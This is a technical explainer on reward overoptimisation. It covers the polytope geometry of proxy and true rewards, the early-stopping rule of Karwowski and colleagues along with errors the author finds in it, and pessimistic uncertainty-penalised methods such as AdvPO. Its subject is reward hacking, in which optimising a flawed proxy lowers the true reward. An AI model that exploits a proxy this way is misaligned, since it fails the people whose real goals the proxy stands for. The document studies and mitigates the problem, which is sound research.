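A small difference in the proxy can change which way a path turns at a face. With the same 20-degree ceiling, the true reward still leans 30 degrees to the left, but the proxy now leans left too. If the proxy leans 19 degrees, the path slides right and the true reward falls by 0.174 per unit. If it leans 21 degrees, the path slides left and the true reward rises at the same rate. The two proxies differ by 2 degrees but lead to opposite ends of the ceiling. The first is only 11 degrees from the true reward, so even a close proxy can make the true reward fall.

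Karwowski and colleagues show a similar switch in a process with two states and two actions, whose polytope is also flat. They train on two proxies, and the true reward rises and then falls for one of them. The paper's text calls this proxy the closer of the two to the true reward, but the reward tables imply the opposite, because the other proxy is the average of this one and the true reward. As the angle between proxy and true reward grows past a critical value, the proxy's best policy switches from one corner of the polytope to another.

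### Why falls become more likely later

The rate at which steepest ascent gains proxy reward, per unit of distance, never increases after a turn. In the ceiling example it drops from 1 to 0.342. If the rate did increase at a turn, a straight line from the start of the slower segment to the end of the faster one would lie inside the polytope, because the polytope is convex. That line would gain the same proxy reward as the bent route and be no longer, so its rate would be higher than the slower segment's. Steepest ascent would therefore have taken the straight line instead.

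The proxy's rate of gain is the length of MR₁ times the cosine of α, the angle between MR₁ and the direction of travel, so a falling rate means that α is growing. If the true reward is at an angle θ to the proxy, its angle to the direction of travel can be as large as α + θ, and the true reward falls when that angle exceeds 90 degrees. At the start α is 0, so the true reward can fall only if θ exceeds 90 degrees. Along the 20-degree ceiling α is 70 degrees, so it can fall for any θ above 20 degrees. The stopping rule in the next section uses the fact that later segments leave less room for error.

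A larger α makes a fall possible for more true rewards, but it doesn't determine whether any particular one falls. With three or more dimensions, the true reward can fall along one face and rise again along the next if the path turns back towards the direction of the true reward.

### How often the fall occurs

To see how common the fall is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small processes of four kinds:

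- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, in which the system moves one cell at a time or waits
- grids with a cliff along the bottom row, where a move next to the cliff has a 50% chance of a fall
- processes with 2 to 512 states, 2 to 4 actions and random transition probabilities
- trees in which each action leads to a different branch, and half of the final branches lead back to the root

The experiments used discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. Each process had two randomly drawn rewards, which were usually negative in ordinary states and positive in states that end the run, with larger penalties on the cliff. A random share of the values, from 10% to 90%, was set to zero. One of the two rewards served as the true reward, and ten proxies mixed it with the other in different proportions. Two random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the proxies covered a wide range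 of angles to the true reward.

The researchers used 27 levels of optimisation pressure, which they varied in two ways. The first, maximal causal entropy, adds a bonus for random behaviour, weighted by α (not the α used earlier), to the proxy and finds the best policy for the sum. The second, Boltzmann rationality, chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the highest expected proxy return after taking that action. In both cases, a large α gives nearly random behaviour, and lowering it moves the policy towards the proxy's optimum.

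The true reward was rescaled so that the worst possible policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, which made processes comparable. The normalised drop height is the highest true reward reached at any level of pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. This drop was above zero in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. The choice between the two methods made little difference.

That percentage is less precise than the number of data points suggests. The total includes both optimisation methods, and each pair of random rewards supplies ten proxies, so there were only about 1,520 independent draws. The percentage also includes drops of any size, and small drops were much more common than large ones. It depends, too, on how the rewards were drawn. In the online discussion of a post by Karwowski and colleagues, one reader called it an "extremely dubious assumption" to pick reward functions uniformly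 at random, since this makes large angles the normal case. Designers try to choose proxies that resemble what they want, which should make the angles smaller. They don't choose the errors at random either, so 19.3% is a poor estimate of how often real proxies fail, though it does show that the fall can happen without a specially constructed example.

### What made the drop larger

In separate experiments on the randomly generated processes, Karwowski and colleagues varied one feature at a time and measured its correlation with the drop. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

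| Feature | Correlation with the size of the drop |
|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and true reward | 0.29 |
| Discount factor | 0.07 |
| Number of actions | −0.06 |
| Number of states | −0.01 (not statistically significant) |

The angle had the clearest effect, as expected from the geometry, but it explained only about 8% of the variation. This is unsurprising because a large angle makes a fall in true reward possible but not certain. True reward also tended to peak earlier for more distant proxies, with a correlation of −0.34.

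The other effects are tiny. On the fitted line, the average drop rises from about 0.3% of the range between the worst and best policies when the discount factor is near 0 to about 1% when it is near 1. The drop is therefore slightly larger when later rewards count for more. Going from 2 actions to 16 lowers the fitted average drop only from 0.85% to 0.70%, though Karwowski and colleagues describe this effect as surprisingly significant. It is statistically significant mainly because there are so many data points. Their p-values match a calculation that treats about 10,000 points from 1,000 runs as independent, even though ten proxies share each run.

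The number of states had no effect, which gives some reason to expect the problem in larger tasks too. But all of these processes are far smaller than the task a language model faces.

### Does real training follow this path?

Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow steepest ascent, because they also climb a gradient. They ran exact steepest ascent on a process with three states and two actions, and the true reward moved along straight segments joined at sharp turns, as the theory predicts. In the larger experiment, they used the two entropy-based methods to approximate steepest ascent.

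Training usually adjusts a network's parameters, and the same small change in parameters can move the occupancy measure a long way or hardly at all. Milosevic and Scherf describe this relationship as highly non-convex, so training may settle on a policy that is only locally best. They also show that widely used methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approximate an ascent in the polytope that limits each step by a KL divergence instead of straight-line distance. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar, 2024) studies another method that moves inside the polytope but doesn't measure distance in a straight line. In a task with one state, this method changes each action's probability in proportion to that probability's current value.

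In the exam example, if the student's choices follow that rule, the shares of idling, reading and hunting are in the ratio 1 : e^(2t) : e^(3t), where t increases with optimisation. Both entropy-based methods give the same path, with t = 1/α. Idling never reaches zero, so the path curves instead of hitting a face. Understanding still rises and then falls, but it peaks at 0.69 instead of 0.8, when the student idles on 22% of evenings. The rise and fall therefore doesn't depend on steepest ascent, though the height and position of the peak do. The proof that proxy progress slows down covers only steepest ascent.

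The difference is probably larger for language models. The reader who questioned the random rewards also warned that language model training is "probably extremely dissimilar" from gradient ascent in this space, so the results can't show that the same mechanism causes overoptimisation in language models. Almost every possible response to a prompt has a tiny probability. Steepest ascent would take the same amount of probability from two responses with equally low scores, even if one is common and the other almost never occurs, so the rare one would reach zero almost at once. Ordinary training works from responses that the model produces, and it has little direct effect on a response that the model never produces.

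## When should optimisation stop if the angle between the two rewards is bounded?

With each turn in a path of steepest ascent, the true reward can start to fall at a smaller angle between it and the proxy. Anyone who knows that the projected angle is at most θ can therefore compute the first turn at which the true reward could fall. Karwowski and colleagues stop optimisation there. In their experiments, this prevented every fall in the true reward, but it also lost about 10% to 44% of that reward on average, depending on the kind of task.

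### A test for a single step

Suppose training changes the policy from A to B. Divide the gain in proxy reward by the straight-line distance between the two occupancy measures. For any θ up to 90 degrees, some true reward within θ of the proxy falls on this step exactly when

(proxy gain) / (distance) < sin θ · ‖MR₁‖,

where ‖MR₁‖ is the length of the projected proxy.

The proof needs only the angle α between the step and MR₁. The proxy gain is the distance times ‖MR₁‖ times cos α, so the inequality means cos α < sin θ. Since sin θ = cos(90° − θ), this is the same as α + θ > 90°.

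Suppose first that the step lowers some true reward within θ of the proxy. The projection of that reward must then be more than 90 degrees from the step. That angle is at most α, the angle from the step to the proxy, plus the angle from the proxy to the true reward, which is at most θ. So α + θ exceeds 90 degrees.

Now suppose that α + θ exceeds 90 degrees. We can rotate MR₁ directly away from the step, in the plane that contains both, by θ or until it points directly opposite the step, whichever comes first. The rotated vector is a possible true reward because it is within θ of the proxy. It is also more than 90 degrees from the step, so the step reduces that reward.

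Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but it fails above 90. Because sin 180° is zero, every step that raises the proxy would pass the test at 180 degrees, even though the true reward could be the proxy with its sign reversed.

In the courier example from the previous section, the reward (0, −1, 3, 0) has the projection (−0.2, −0.6, 2.2, −1.4), whose length is 2.68. Changing from "always stay" to "move to the shop, then stay" gains 2 over a distance of √6, or 2.45. This is a gain of 0.82 per unit of distance, which is 0.304 times the projection's length. Since sin 17.7° = 0.304, the step is safe if the true reward is within 17.7 degrees of the proxy. If θ is any larger, there is a compatible true reward under which the courier should have stayed at home.

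### From the test to a stopping rule

The rule applies this test before every step and stops at the first step that fails. No compatible true reward decreases on a step that passes, so the final policy is at least as good as every earlier one, whichever compatible reward is the true one. This holds for any path, even if training uses a method other than steepest ascent.

Showing that the rule doesn't stop too soon also requires assuming that the path is concave, meaning that the rate of proxy gain per unit of distance never rises. Then once one step fails the test, all later steps fail too, and each lowers some compatible true reward.

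Steepest ascent allows a slightly stronger conclusion. Every later policy on the path is worse than the stopped policy under at least one compatible true reward. Because the polytope is convex, the straight line from the stopping point to any later policy was an available direction. Steepest ascent follows the direction in which the proxy reward rises fastest, and that direction failed the test, so the straight line fails as well.

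In the ceiling example, the proxy has length 1 and points straight up. With θ = 30 degrees, the threshold is sin 30° = 0.5. The initial climb gains 1 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so optimisation continues to the ceiling. Moving along the 20-degree ceiling gains only 0.342 per unit, so optimisation stops where the path meets it. Moving along the 40-degree ceiling gains 0.643 per unit, so optimisation continues.

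If the true reward leans 30 degrees to the left, stopping at the 20-degree ceiling avoids the fall of 0.87. But if it leans 30 degrees to the right, stopping forgoes a gain of 0.766 per unit, or 3.83 over the 5-unit slide. The rule stops in both cases because the proxy and the angle are the same.

Only true rewards that lean between 20 and 30 degrees to the left fall along this ceiling. That is a sixth of the range from 30 degrees left to 30 degrees right, and everything else in the range rises. (Karwowski and colleagues write that just past the stopping point "exactly one" compatible reward would almost surely decrease. That describes a path that curves gradually through the threshold. At a sharp turn like this one, a whole range of rewards starts to fall at once.)

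With more dimensions, only a tiny fraction of the possible true rewards may fall. Suppose the polytope has 101 dimensions, the path has just turned onto a 20-degree ceiling, and the true reward leans 30 degrees from the proxy in a random direction. The true reward falls only if it leans almost directly away from the path, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. If the proxy's errors were random, we would almost never have reason to stop here. But errors are often not random, and that is the reason to stop. For example, a bounty on dead snakes overrates snake farming, which is also the behaviour that collects the most bounty.

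Anyone who implements the rule should work from the theorem, because the printed pseudocode has two errors. Both the preprint by Karwowski and colleagues and the conference version reverse the loop condition, continuing while the rate is at most the threshold. A loop that started in the interior of the polytope would therefore end before its first step. Both versions also compute the threshold from the length of the original proxy instead of the projected one. Potential shaping can make the original proxy arbitrarily long without changing how it ranks policies, so this second error can make the rule stop far too soon. With it, the courier's step would pass only up to 15 degrees for the original reward and 11 degrees for the shaped one, instead of 17.7 degrees for both.

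### The best worst case among all policies

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a fully pessimistic rule, which selects the policy with the best worst case, whether or not it lies on the optimisation path.

Choose a baseline policy, such as the one where optimisation starts, and consider the displacement from its occupancy measure to that of a candidate policy. Split the displacement into a part of length p along the projected proxy and a part of length q at right angles to it. The proxy provides information about the first part only. Among all true rewards within θ of the proxy and of the same projected length, the worst one leans by θ directly away from the second part. Under that reward, the candidate's gain over the baseline is

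‖MR₁‖ · (p cos θ − q sin θ).

This is the candidate's guaranteed gain, provided that θ and the displacement's angle to the proxy sum to at most 180 degrees. Dividing by the constant ‖MR₁‖ cos θ shows that the best policy maximises p − q tan θ, which is the proxy with a penalty on sideways movement. There is no penalty at θ = 0, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees, until the only acceptable movement is straight along the projected proxy. The expression is concave, so any local maximum is global, and standard convex optimisation methods can find it when the process is small enough to write down.

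The published formula uses the occupancy measure itself instead of its displacement from a baseline. The paper justifies this by equating a policy's return with the dot product of its occupancy measure and the projected reward, but the projection preserves only differences in return. The courier's three policies have returns of 0, 2 and −1.33, while the dot products are −0.4, 1.6 and −1.73, each too low by 0.4.

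A constant like this doesn't matter when there is only one reward, because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. But a worst-case rule takes the lowest return across many possible true rewards, and each reward has its own constant. Potential shaping can change that constant to any value without changing how the reward ranks policies. So the projections of the true rewards alone don't determine which reward gives a policy its lowest return. Subtracting the baseline's return under each reward cancels the constants.

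The best worst-case policy then depends on the choice of baseline. Under the 20-degree ceiling with θ = 30 degrees, it is the point on the ceiling directly above the baseline. If the baseline is the starting policy, the stopping rule stops at the same point. Moving the baseline 3 units to the right also moves the best worst-case policy 3 units to the right.

In three dimensions the two rules can disagree even when the baseline is the starting policy. Suppose θ is again 30 degrees, and the path climbs 2 units, slides 2 units along a 40-degree ceiling and then meets a wall. It can continue only along the edge between the ceiling and the wall, which turns its horizontal direction by about 53 degrees and gains 0.455 of proxy reward per unit. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the early-stopping rule stops at the wall, where the guaranteed gain over the starting policy is 2.08. Continuing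 for another 1.5 units along the edge would raise the guaranteed gain to 2.15, the highest any policy in this example achieves.

Some compatible true reward falls along that edge, as the theorem requires. But that reward doesn't determine the worst case, because it had gained more than the others earlier on the path. Karwowski and colleagues claim that the stopped policy has the best worst case of any policy on the path. This is true if one measures gains and losses from the stopped policy, but it can be false if one measures them from the start.

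The difference in this example is small, but it might be greater in larger processes. Karwowski and colleagues tested only the stopping rule, so there is no experimental evidence on how much the pessimistic rule would recover.

### How much true reward can stopping lose?

Karwowski and colleagues offer an upper limit on the regret. If both rewards have length 1 and are at an angle θ, they claim that the regret is at most

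(diameter of the polytope) − (distance from the first policy to the last) · cos θ.

The diameter is the largest distance between any two occupancy measures, and the best policy can't beat the starting one by more than that. The second term is supposed to be the true reward already gained. The proof counts a gain of cos θ for every unit of distance, which is correct only until the first turn.

The exam example shows that this can break the bound. If we treat each evening as a separate task, the occupancy measure is the share of evenings spent on each activity. We assume the student starts by idling every evening. After projection and rescaling to length 1, marks and understanding are 79 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.189.

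On the first segment, the student replaces idling with reading on 20% of evenings and hunting for the questions on 80%. Over this distance of 1.30, understanding rises by 0.245 on the rescaled measure, which is 1.30 × 0.189, as the proof assumes. The student then replaces reading with hunting until only hunting remains, and understanding falls back to its starting level. The distance from the starting point is now 1.41, which is also the diameter of this polytope. The formula still includes a gain of 0.27 and gives a limit of 1.15, but the regret is 1.22.

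The limit can be corrected. On a step at an angle α to the projected proxy, a true reward within θ of the proxy gains at least cos(α + θ) per unit of distance. Adding up these minimum gains over the steps gives a total that the policy is certain to have gained, and subtracting that total from the diameter gives a valid limit. The stopping rule ends the path just before a step's minimum gain would become negative.

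Even the corrected limit gives little information unless the path has crossed much of the polytope. Karwowski and colleagues suggest roughly estimating the polytope's diameter as 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 when γ is 0.99.

### What happened in the experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule by reusing the 30,400 combinations of process, rewards and optimisation method. The true reward had fallen in 19.3% of them without the rule, but it never fell when the rule was applied.

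This result mostly confirms that the rule still works when steepest ascent is approximated. The theorem already guarantees that no accepted step lowers the true reward, provided that θ is large enough. Exact steepest ascent required too much computation for most of these processes, so the researchers applied the test to the sequence of policies that the two entropy-based methods produced. They had also constructed both rewards, so they knew the angle between them. The experiments therefore don't show how the rule performs when θ has to be estimated.

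The table shows the percentage of true reward that the rule lost compared with optimising the proxy fully, when the optimisation method was maximal causal entropy. The means for Boltzmann rationality are within about two percentage points of those in the table.

| Kind of process | Mean loss | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44.5 | 12.9 | 44.4 | 71.8 | 14.4 |
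| Grid with a penalty-free route | 41.2 | 7.6 | 36.1 | 70.0 | 62.4 |
| Grid with random penalties | 28.8 | 3.7 | 21.1 | 46.5 | 20.6 |
| Tree | 20.1 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 35.6 | 48.5 |
| Random transitions | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 14.9 | 43.0 |

The means hide a wide spread. In half of the random-transition runs the rule cost almost nothing, while every kind of process had runs in which it cost practically everything. Across all kinds, the average loss was about 26%. (For 320 of the combinations there is no figure, because the implementation was numerically unstable.)

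Most of this loss follows from how seldom there was anything to prevent. In four runs out of five the true reward would never have fallen, so full optimisation already ended at the highest true reward on the path, and stopping sooner could only lose some of it. It is more surprising that the rule usually lost reward even in the remaining runs. There, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a straight line to the loss as a function of the drop that the rule prevented:

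loss = 0.388 − 1.863 × drop.

The expected loss is therefore about 39% when the drop is close to zero. The rule breaks even only when the drop would have been about 21% of the range between the worst and the best policy, and drops that large were rare. The line accounts for 23% of the variation, so individual runs could differ greatly from its predictions.

The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. When θ is small, the threshold is low, and the path may reach the proxy's optimum without failing the test. In the three-state process, where the researchers could follow steepest ascent exactly, the rule let optimisation run to the end for two of the five proxies. For two others, it stopped optimisation immediately after the path had turned too far from the proxy.

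Karwowski and colleagues call the size of the losses somewhat surprising, and recommend the method mainly where avoiding overoptimisation is essential. Such losses might be acceptable for a system that could do serious damage, but the guarantee covers only the average return. Individual runs can still go badly, because a policy whose optimisation stopped early tends to keep some randomness in its choices.

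### Measuring the distance and the angle

The test needs the occupancy measure of every policy on the path. One can estimate it by running the policy many times and counting how often it takes each action in each state, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of resources and give noisy estimates. One can also solve a system of linear equations, η = (I − γΠT)⁻¹Πμ, where T contains the transition probabilities, Π the policy's action probabilities and μ the starting distribution. The paper omits γ, but without it the matrix has no inverse in a process that never ends. The occupancy measure for a 14-by-14 grid with five actions has 980 entries, which is manageable. A language model has far too many possible responses for either method to cover them all.

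Computing the projection also takes a lot of computation, since the formula for M requires inverting a matrix with one row per state. Karwowski and colleagues sketch, but didn't implement, a method that needs less. It would train two potential functions against each other. One produces a shaping reward that overlaps with the proxy as much as possible, and the other reshapes the proxy to remove the overlap. When neither can improve further, what remains of the proxy is its projection.

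The angle itself is harder to obtain. In a task with a single state, projecting a reward just subtracts its average over all actions. The cosine of the projected angle is then the ordinary correlation between proxy and true reward, with every action counting equally. This gives a sense of how accurate a proxy must be:

| Correlation with the true reward | Angle | Share of its initial rate at which the proxy must still be rising |
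|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.87 |

The path could continue along a 20-degree ceiling only if the correlation were at least 0.94.

The projected angle is one of the STARC metrics, a family of distances between rewards. *STARC* (2023) shows that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for two rewards to rank policies similarly, which is a good reason to state the assumption as a bound on this angle. But one can't assume a small distance by default. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all pairs of reward functions are approximately at right angles. With θ = 90 degrees, the rule permits movement only straight along the projected proxy. Assuming a smaller θ requires evidence that this particular proxy resembles the true reward.

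Karwowski and colleagues suggest two sources of evidence for a bound on the angle. If the proxy comes from reward learning, the learning algorithm and the amount of data may imply a bound. If there is an expensive way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement, one can compare the two rewards on a sample. Suppose experts score 100 actions drawn uniformly at random in a single-state task, and their scores correlate at 0.90 with the proxy. That suggests an angle of 26 degrees, but the sample might overstate the correlation. If the scores are roughly normal, the standard 95% lower limit on the correlation is 0.86, so θ should be about 30 degrees.

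The sample has to be uniform over all actions because the angle weights them equally. For a language model, almost every string of word fragments is gibberish, so the experts would mostly score gibberish, and the correlation would mainly measure how closely the reward model's scores for it match theirs. A sample of ordinary responses would be more informative about ordinary use, but it would not measure the angle in the theorem.

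Setting θ too low can remove the protection. In the ceiling example, suppose the true reward leans 30 degrees to the left but the rule's limit is set to 15 degrees. The threshold is then 0.26, which the 20-degree ceiling exceeds at 0.342, so the policy slides all the way, as it would have done without the rule. A limit of 25 degrees is also too low, but its threshold of 0.42 would have stopped the path at the right place. A small underestimate may therefore do no harm or remove all the protection, and it is impossible to tell which from the proxy reward alone. A limit of 45 degrees is too high, because its threshold of 0.71 would also end optimisation at the 40-degree ceiling, where the true reward would have kept rising.

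### Does the rule stop too early to be useful?

In the online discussion of a post by Karwowski and colleagues, one reader guessed that the rule would "stop so early as to be useless". The reader's example was a proxy that gives the video game character Mario a point for every unit he moves right. At first, optimisation makes Mario walk right more often, so he also falls into the first pit more often than he would with random button presses. A true reward that gives points for falling into pits would therefore rise at first too, then fall as further optimisation teaches Mario to jump over the pit. A rule that protects every such reward would have to stop before Mario cleared the first pit.

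Another commenter replied that the limit on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy, so the rule only has to protect rewards within θ of the proxy, not every reward that rises at first. The commenter added that the reader seemed to be picturing gradients in the space of policies, whereas the paper works with occupancy measures. How to obtain the limit on the angle remained "a pretty big question", and the commenter didn't yet think highly of any existing ideas for doing so.

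The reply is right about a reward that consists only of points for pits, but a mixture of that reward and the proxy is harder to exclude. If we ignore the projection and assume the game has 10,000 combinations of state and action, each with a proxy reward of 1 or −1, the proxy is a vector of length 100. Adding a bonus of 57 points to the single combination in which Mario falls into the pit turns this vector by just under 30 degrees. With θ = 30 degrees, the rule must therefore allow for a true reward under which one fall is worth 57 steps to the right. The bound on the angle doesn't rule out stopping at the pit, which depends on how much proxy reward the jump gains for the distance it covers.

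The experiments support the reader for some tasks and not for others. The median loss was only 0.1% on processes with random transitions, so the method can be useful there. But it was 44% on the grids with a cliff, which are the closest of these tasks to a game with pits.

### Asking for better information instead of stopping

When a step fails the test, one can also learn more about the true reward. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues describe an iterative version of the rule that does this. It assumes an oracle, an idealised source of information that takes the current proxy and its angle limit and returns a better proxy with a new limit. The limits must always be valid and shrink towards zero as the requests continue.

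The algorithm follows steepest ascent on the current proxy as long as the steps pass the test. When a step fails, it consults the oracle, repeatedly if necessary, until a step passes. Every accepted step still satisfies the theorem, so the true reward never falls. The algorithm requests information only when it could affect the decision. In the ceiling example, it needs no information about the true reward's direction during the climb, because the true reward rises in either case. At the 20-degree ceiling, the answer determines whether to continue, so a resource-intensive evaluation is worthwhile there. If the ceiling sloped at 40 degrees, the algorithm would not need to consult the oracle.

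Karwowski and colleagues claim that the algorithm ends at the best policy for the true reward. They argue that because a polytope has finitely many faces, the proxy and the true reward never point in opposing directions along any face if the angle between them is below some small threshold. Once the limit on the angle is below that threshold, following the proxy also raises the true reward, so a finite number of requests should be enough.

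As written, though, the algorithm can stop too soon. Suppose θ is 10 degrees, and the path follows a ceiling that rises at 40 degrees to a peak, then descends to the right at 5 degrees. Every step up to the peak passes the test. At the peak no direction raises the proxy, so the algorithm ends without consulting the oracle. But if the true reward points 10 degrees to the right of the proxy, continuing down the slope would have gained 0.087 of true reward per unit of distance.

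To close this gap, the algorithm should keep consulting the oracle before finishing, until every direction away from the peak either raises the proxy or lowers it by at least sin θ · ‖MR₁‖ per unit of distance. If any direction raises the proxy, optimisation can resume. Otherwise, the same theorem, applied to the reversed step, shows that moving away from the peak cannot increase any compatible true reward. If the true reward has a single best policy, this check is always conclusive when θ is small enough.

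Karwowski and colleagues expect this algorithm to provide a theoretical basis for practical training that alternates between optimising a cheap proxy and collecting human feedback. They report no experiments with it. Whether it is practical would depend on how many requests to the oracle a realistic task needs, and on whether human feedback can replace the oracle, since each answer must include both a better reward and a valid limit on the angle.

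## What does subtracting an uncertainty estimate from the proxy guarantee?

A reward model usually scores familiar kinds of response more accurately than unfamiliar ones. A separate error limit for each response can express this difference, unlike a single limit on the angle between two rewards. Let u(y) be the largest error the proxy can make on response y, in either direction. The pessimistic rule picks the response for which the proxy score minus u(y) is highest.

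| Response | Proxy score | Uncertainty u | Lowest possible true reward | Highest possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Plain maximisation picks C, which might be worth only 0.4. The pessimistic rule picks B, which is worth at least 0.7.

### Whose uncertainty counts

Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the proxy, and let r(π), r̂(π) and u(π) be their averages and the average uncertainty over responses from a policy π. Suppose the pessimistic rule returns the policy π̂, and let π* be any policy we want to compare it with. Then:

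1. r(π*) ≤ r̂(π*) + u(π*), because the proxy underrates π* by at most u(π*).
2. r̂(π*) − u(π*) ≤ r̂(π̂) − u(π̂), because the rule chose π̂ for having the highest cautious score.
3. r̂(π̂) − u(π̂) ≤ r(π̂), because the proxy overrates π̂ by at most u(π̂).

The right side of line 1 equals the left side of line 2 plus 2u(π*). Combining the lines gives r(π*) ≤ r(π̂) + 2u(π*), so the regret is at most 2u(π*), twice the average uncertainty under the comparison policy. This bound does not depend on the uncertainty of the policy that the rule returns.

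With plain maximisation, the uncertainty at the chosen policy doesn't drop out. If π′ has the highest proxy score, its regret can be as large as the amount by which the proxy underrates π* plus the amount by which it overrates π′, as shown earlier. The regret is therefore at most u(π*) + u(π′). Heavy optimisation tends to end up where the proxy overrates responses most, and u is often large there.

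In the table, plain maximisation picks C and can lose 0.5 compared with B, if B is worth 0.9 and C is worth 0.4. The pessimistic rule picks B and can lose up to 0.9 compared with C, if C is worth 1.6 and B is worth 0.7. So although the pessimistic rule maximises the guaranteed reward, it doesn't minimise the worst possible regret. It keeps regret small only against policies that the proxy scores accurately.

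### Estimating u from repeated trials

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) split regret the same way, into error under the policy the algorithm returns and error under the best policy. They illustrate the split with a choice among actions whose rewards are noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of N trials has a standard error of 1/√N.

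Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and has 10,000 trials, while a hundred others are worth 0 and have one trial each. Every average is unbiased, but the highest of the hundred single trials is typically about 2.5, so choosing the action with the highest average almost always selects a worthless one. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the errors and the choice.

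With 95% probability, the estimates for all 101 actions are within about 3.5 standard errors of their true values. So u is about 3.5 for the actions with one trial and 0.035 for the good one. After the subtraction, the good action scores about 0.47 and the best of the others about −1. The pessimistic rule picks the good action, and its regret against that action is at most 0.07 when these limits hold. With 10,000 rarely tried actions instead of a hundred, the multiplier rises only from 3.5 to about 4.6.

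For tasks with many steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step and subtract the uncertainty from the estimated value of every action at each step.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

A language model rarely produces the same long response twice, so engineers can't average repeated trials of each response and have to generalise from some responses to others. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is linear, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a known list of d features for prompt s and response a, such as the numbers in the last layer of a pretrained language model, and θ is an unknown list of weights. It also assumes that raters choose between two responses with the probabilities that reward models usually assume. The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the list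 of weights that makes the raters' choices most probable.

The next step is to find all the weights that fit the data reasonably well. For each comparison, take the difference x between the two responses' features, and let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the n comparisons. The confidence region contains every θ for which

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f², where f = C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

This region is an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed and wide in the others. It contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. B is the maximum allowed length of θ, λ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible, and C is a constant not specified in the theorem. γ is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. If raters almost always agree, γ is tiny and the region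 is wide, because it is hard to estimate the size of a reward difference from near-unanimous choices.

(The lemma prints a value of γ that is too large. If L is the greatest length of a feature vector, rewards can reach LB in either direction, so two rewards can differ by 2LB. The proof uses 2LB, but the lemma uses LB. For LB = 2, the correct region is about six times as wide.)

The rule scores each policy by its lowest average reward over the region. This equals the estimated reward minus

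u(π) = f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)(φ(π) − v)‖,

where φ(π) is the policy's average feature vector and v is a baseline. Zhu and colleagues show why v is needed with two responses that have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals nothing about the weight of the feature they share, so without a baseline the uncertainty about both can be enormous, even though the shared feature can't affect which is better. Taking (1, 0) as the baseline removes the problem.

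The baseline v also acts as a fallback. A response with the same features as v has no uncertainty, so the rule chooses another response only if the data show with some confidence that it is better. If (1, 1) were the baseline, that response would have this advantage instead. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

The three-line argument applies to whole policies too, so the regret is at most 2u(π*) with probability at least 1 − δ. For well-covered comparison policies, this limit shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The rate is slow for a real reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B. With that many features and 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 0.2, before it is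 multiplied by C, 1/γ and the coverage term. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to penalise than for computing a limit on the regret.

### A case where the greedy policy fails

Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four actions in which simply maximising the estimated reward keeps failing, no matter how much data there is. The true weights of the two relevant features are −1 and 0.1.

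| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between a₂ and a₃, is the only evidence about the first feature. There is a 27% chance that the rater wrongly prefers a₂. When that happens, the estimated weight of the first feature is positive, so the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. More comparisons of a₁ and a₂ don't help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, and for large n it is about 0.27.

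The pessimistic rule avoids a₁ and a₂ because, as long as the region contains the true weights, their lowest possible rewards are at most −0.9 and −1, while a₃ scores exactly 0 with a baseline of zero. The rule picks a₃ until there are enough comparisons to show that the second feature has a positive weight, and then it picks a₄. The true reward of a₃ is only 0.1 lower than that of a₄.

### AdvPO: uncertainty from the last layer

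Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. A practical version comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. Their method, AdvPO, treats the last layer of the trained reward model as the features. If e is a response's last-layer vector, its uncertainty is

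u = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the training comparisons.

Suppose λ = 1 and every vector has length 1. Then u = 0.1b if 99 training responses point in the same direction as e and the rest are at right angles to it, and u = b if all of them are at right angles to e. With 4,096 features, the calculation takes about 17 million multiplications per response, few compared with the number needed to run a model with 7 billion parameters. It also avoids training an ensemble, the more common way to estimate u.

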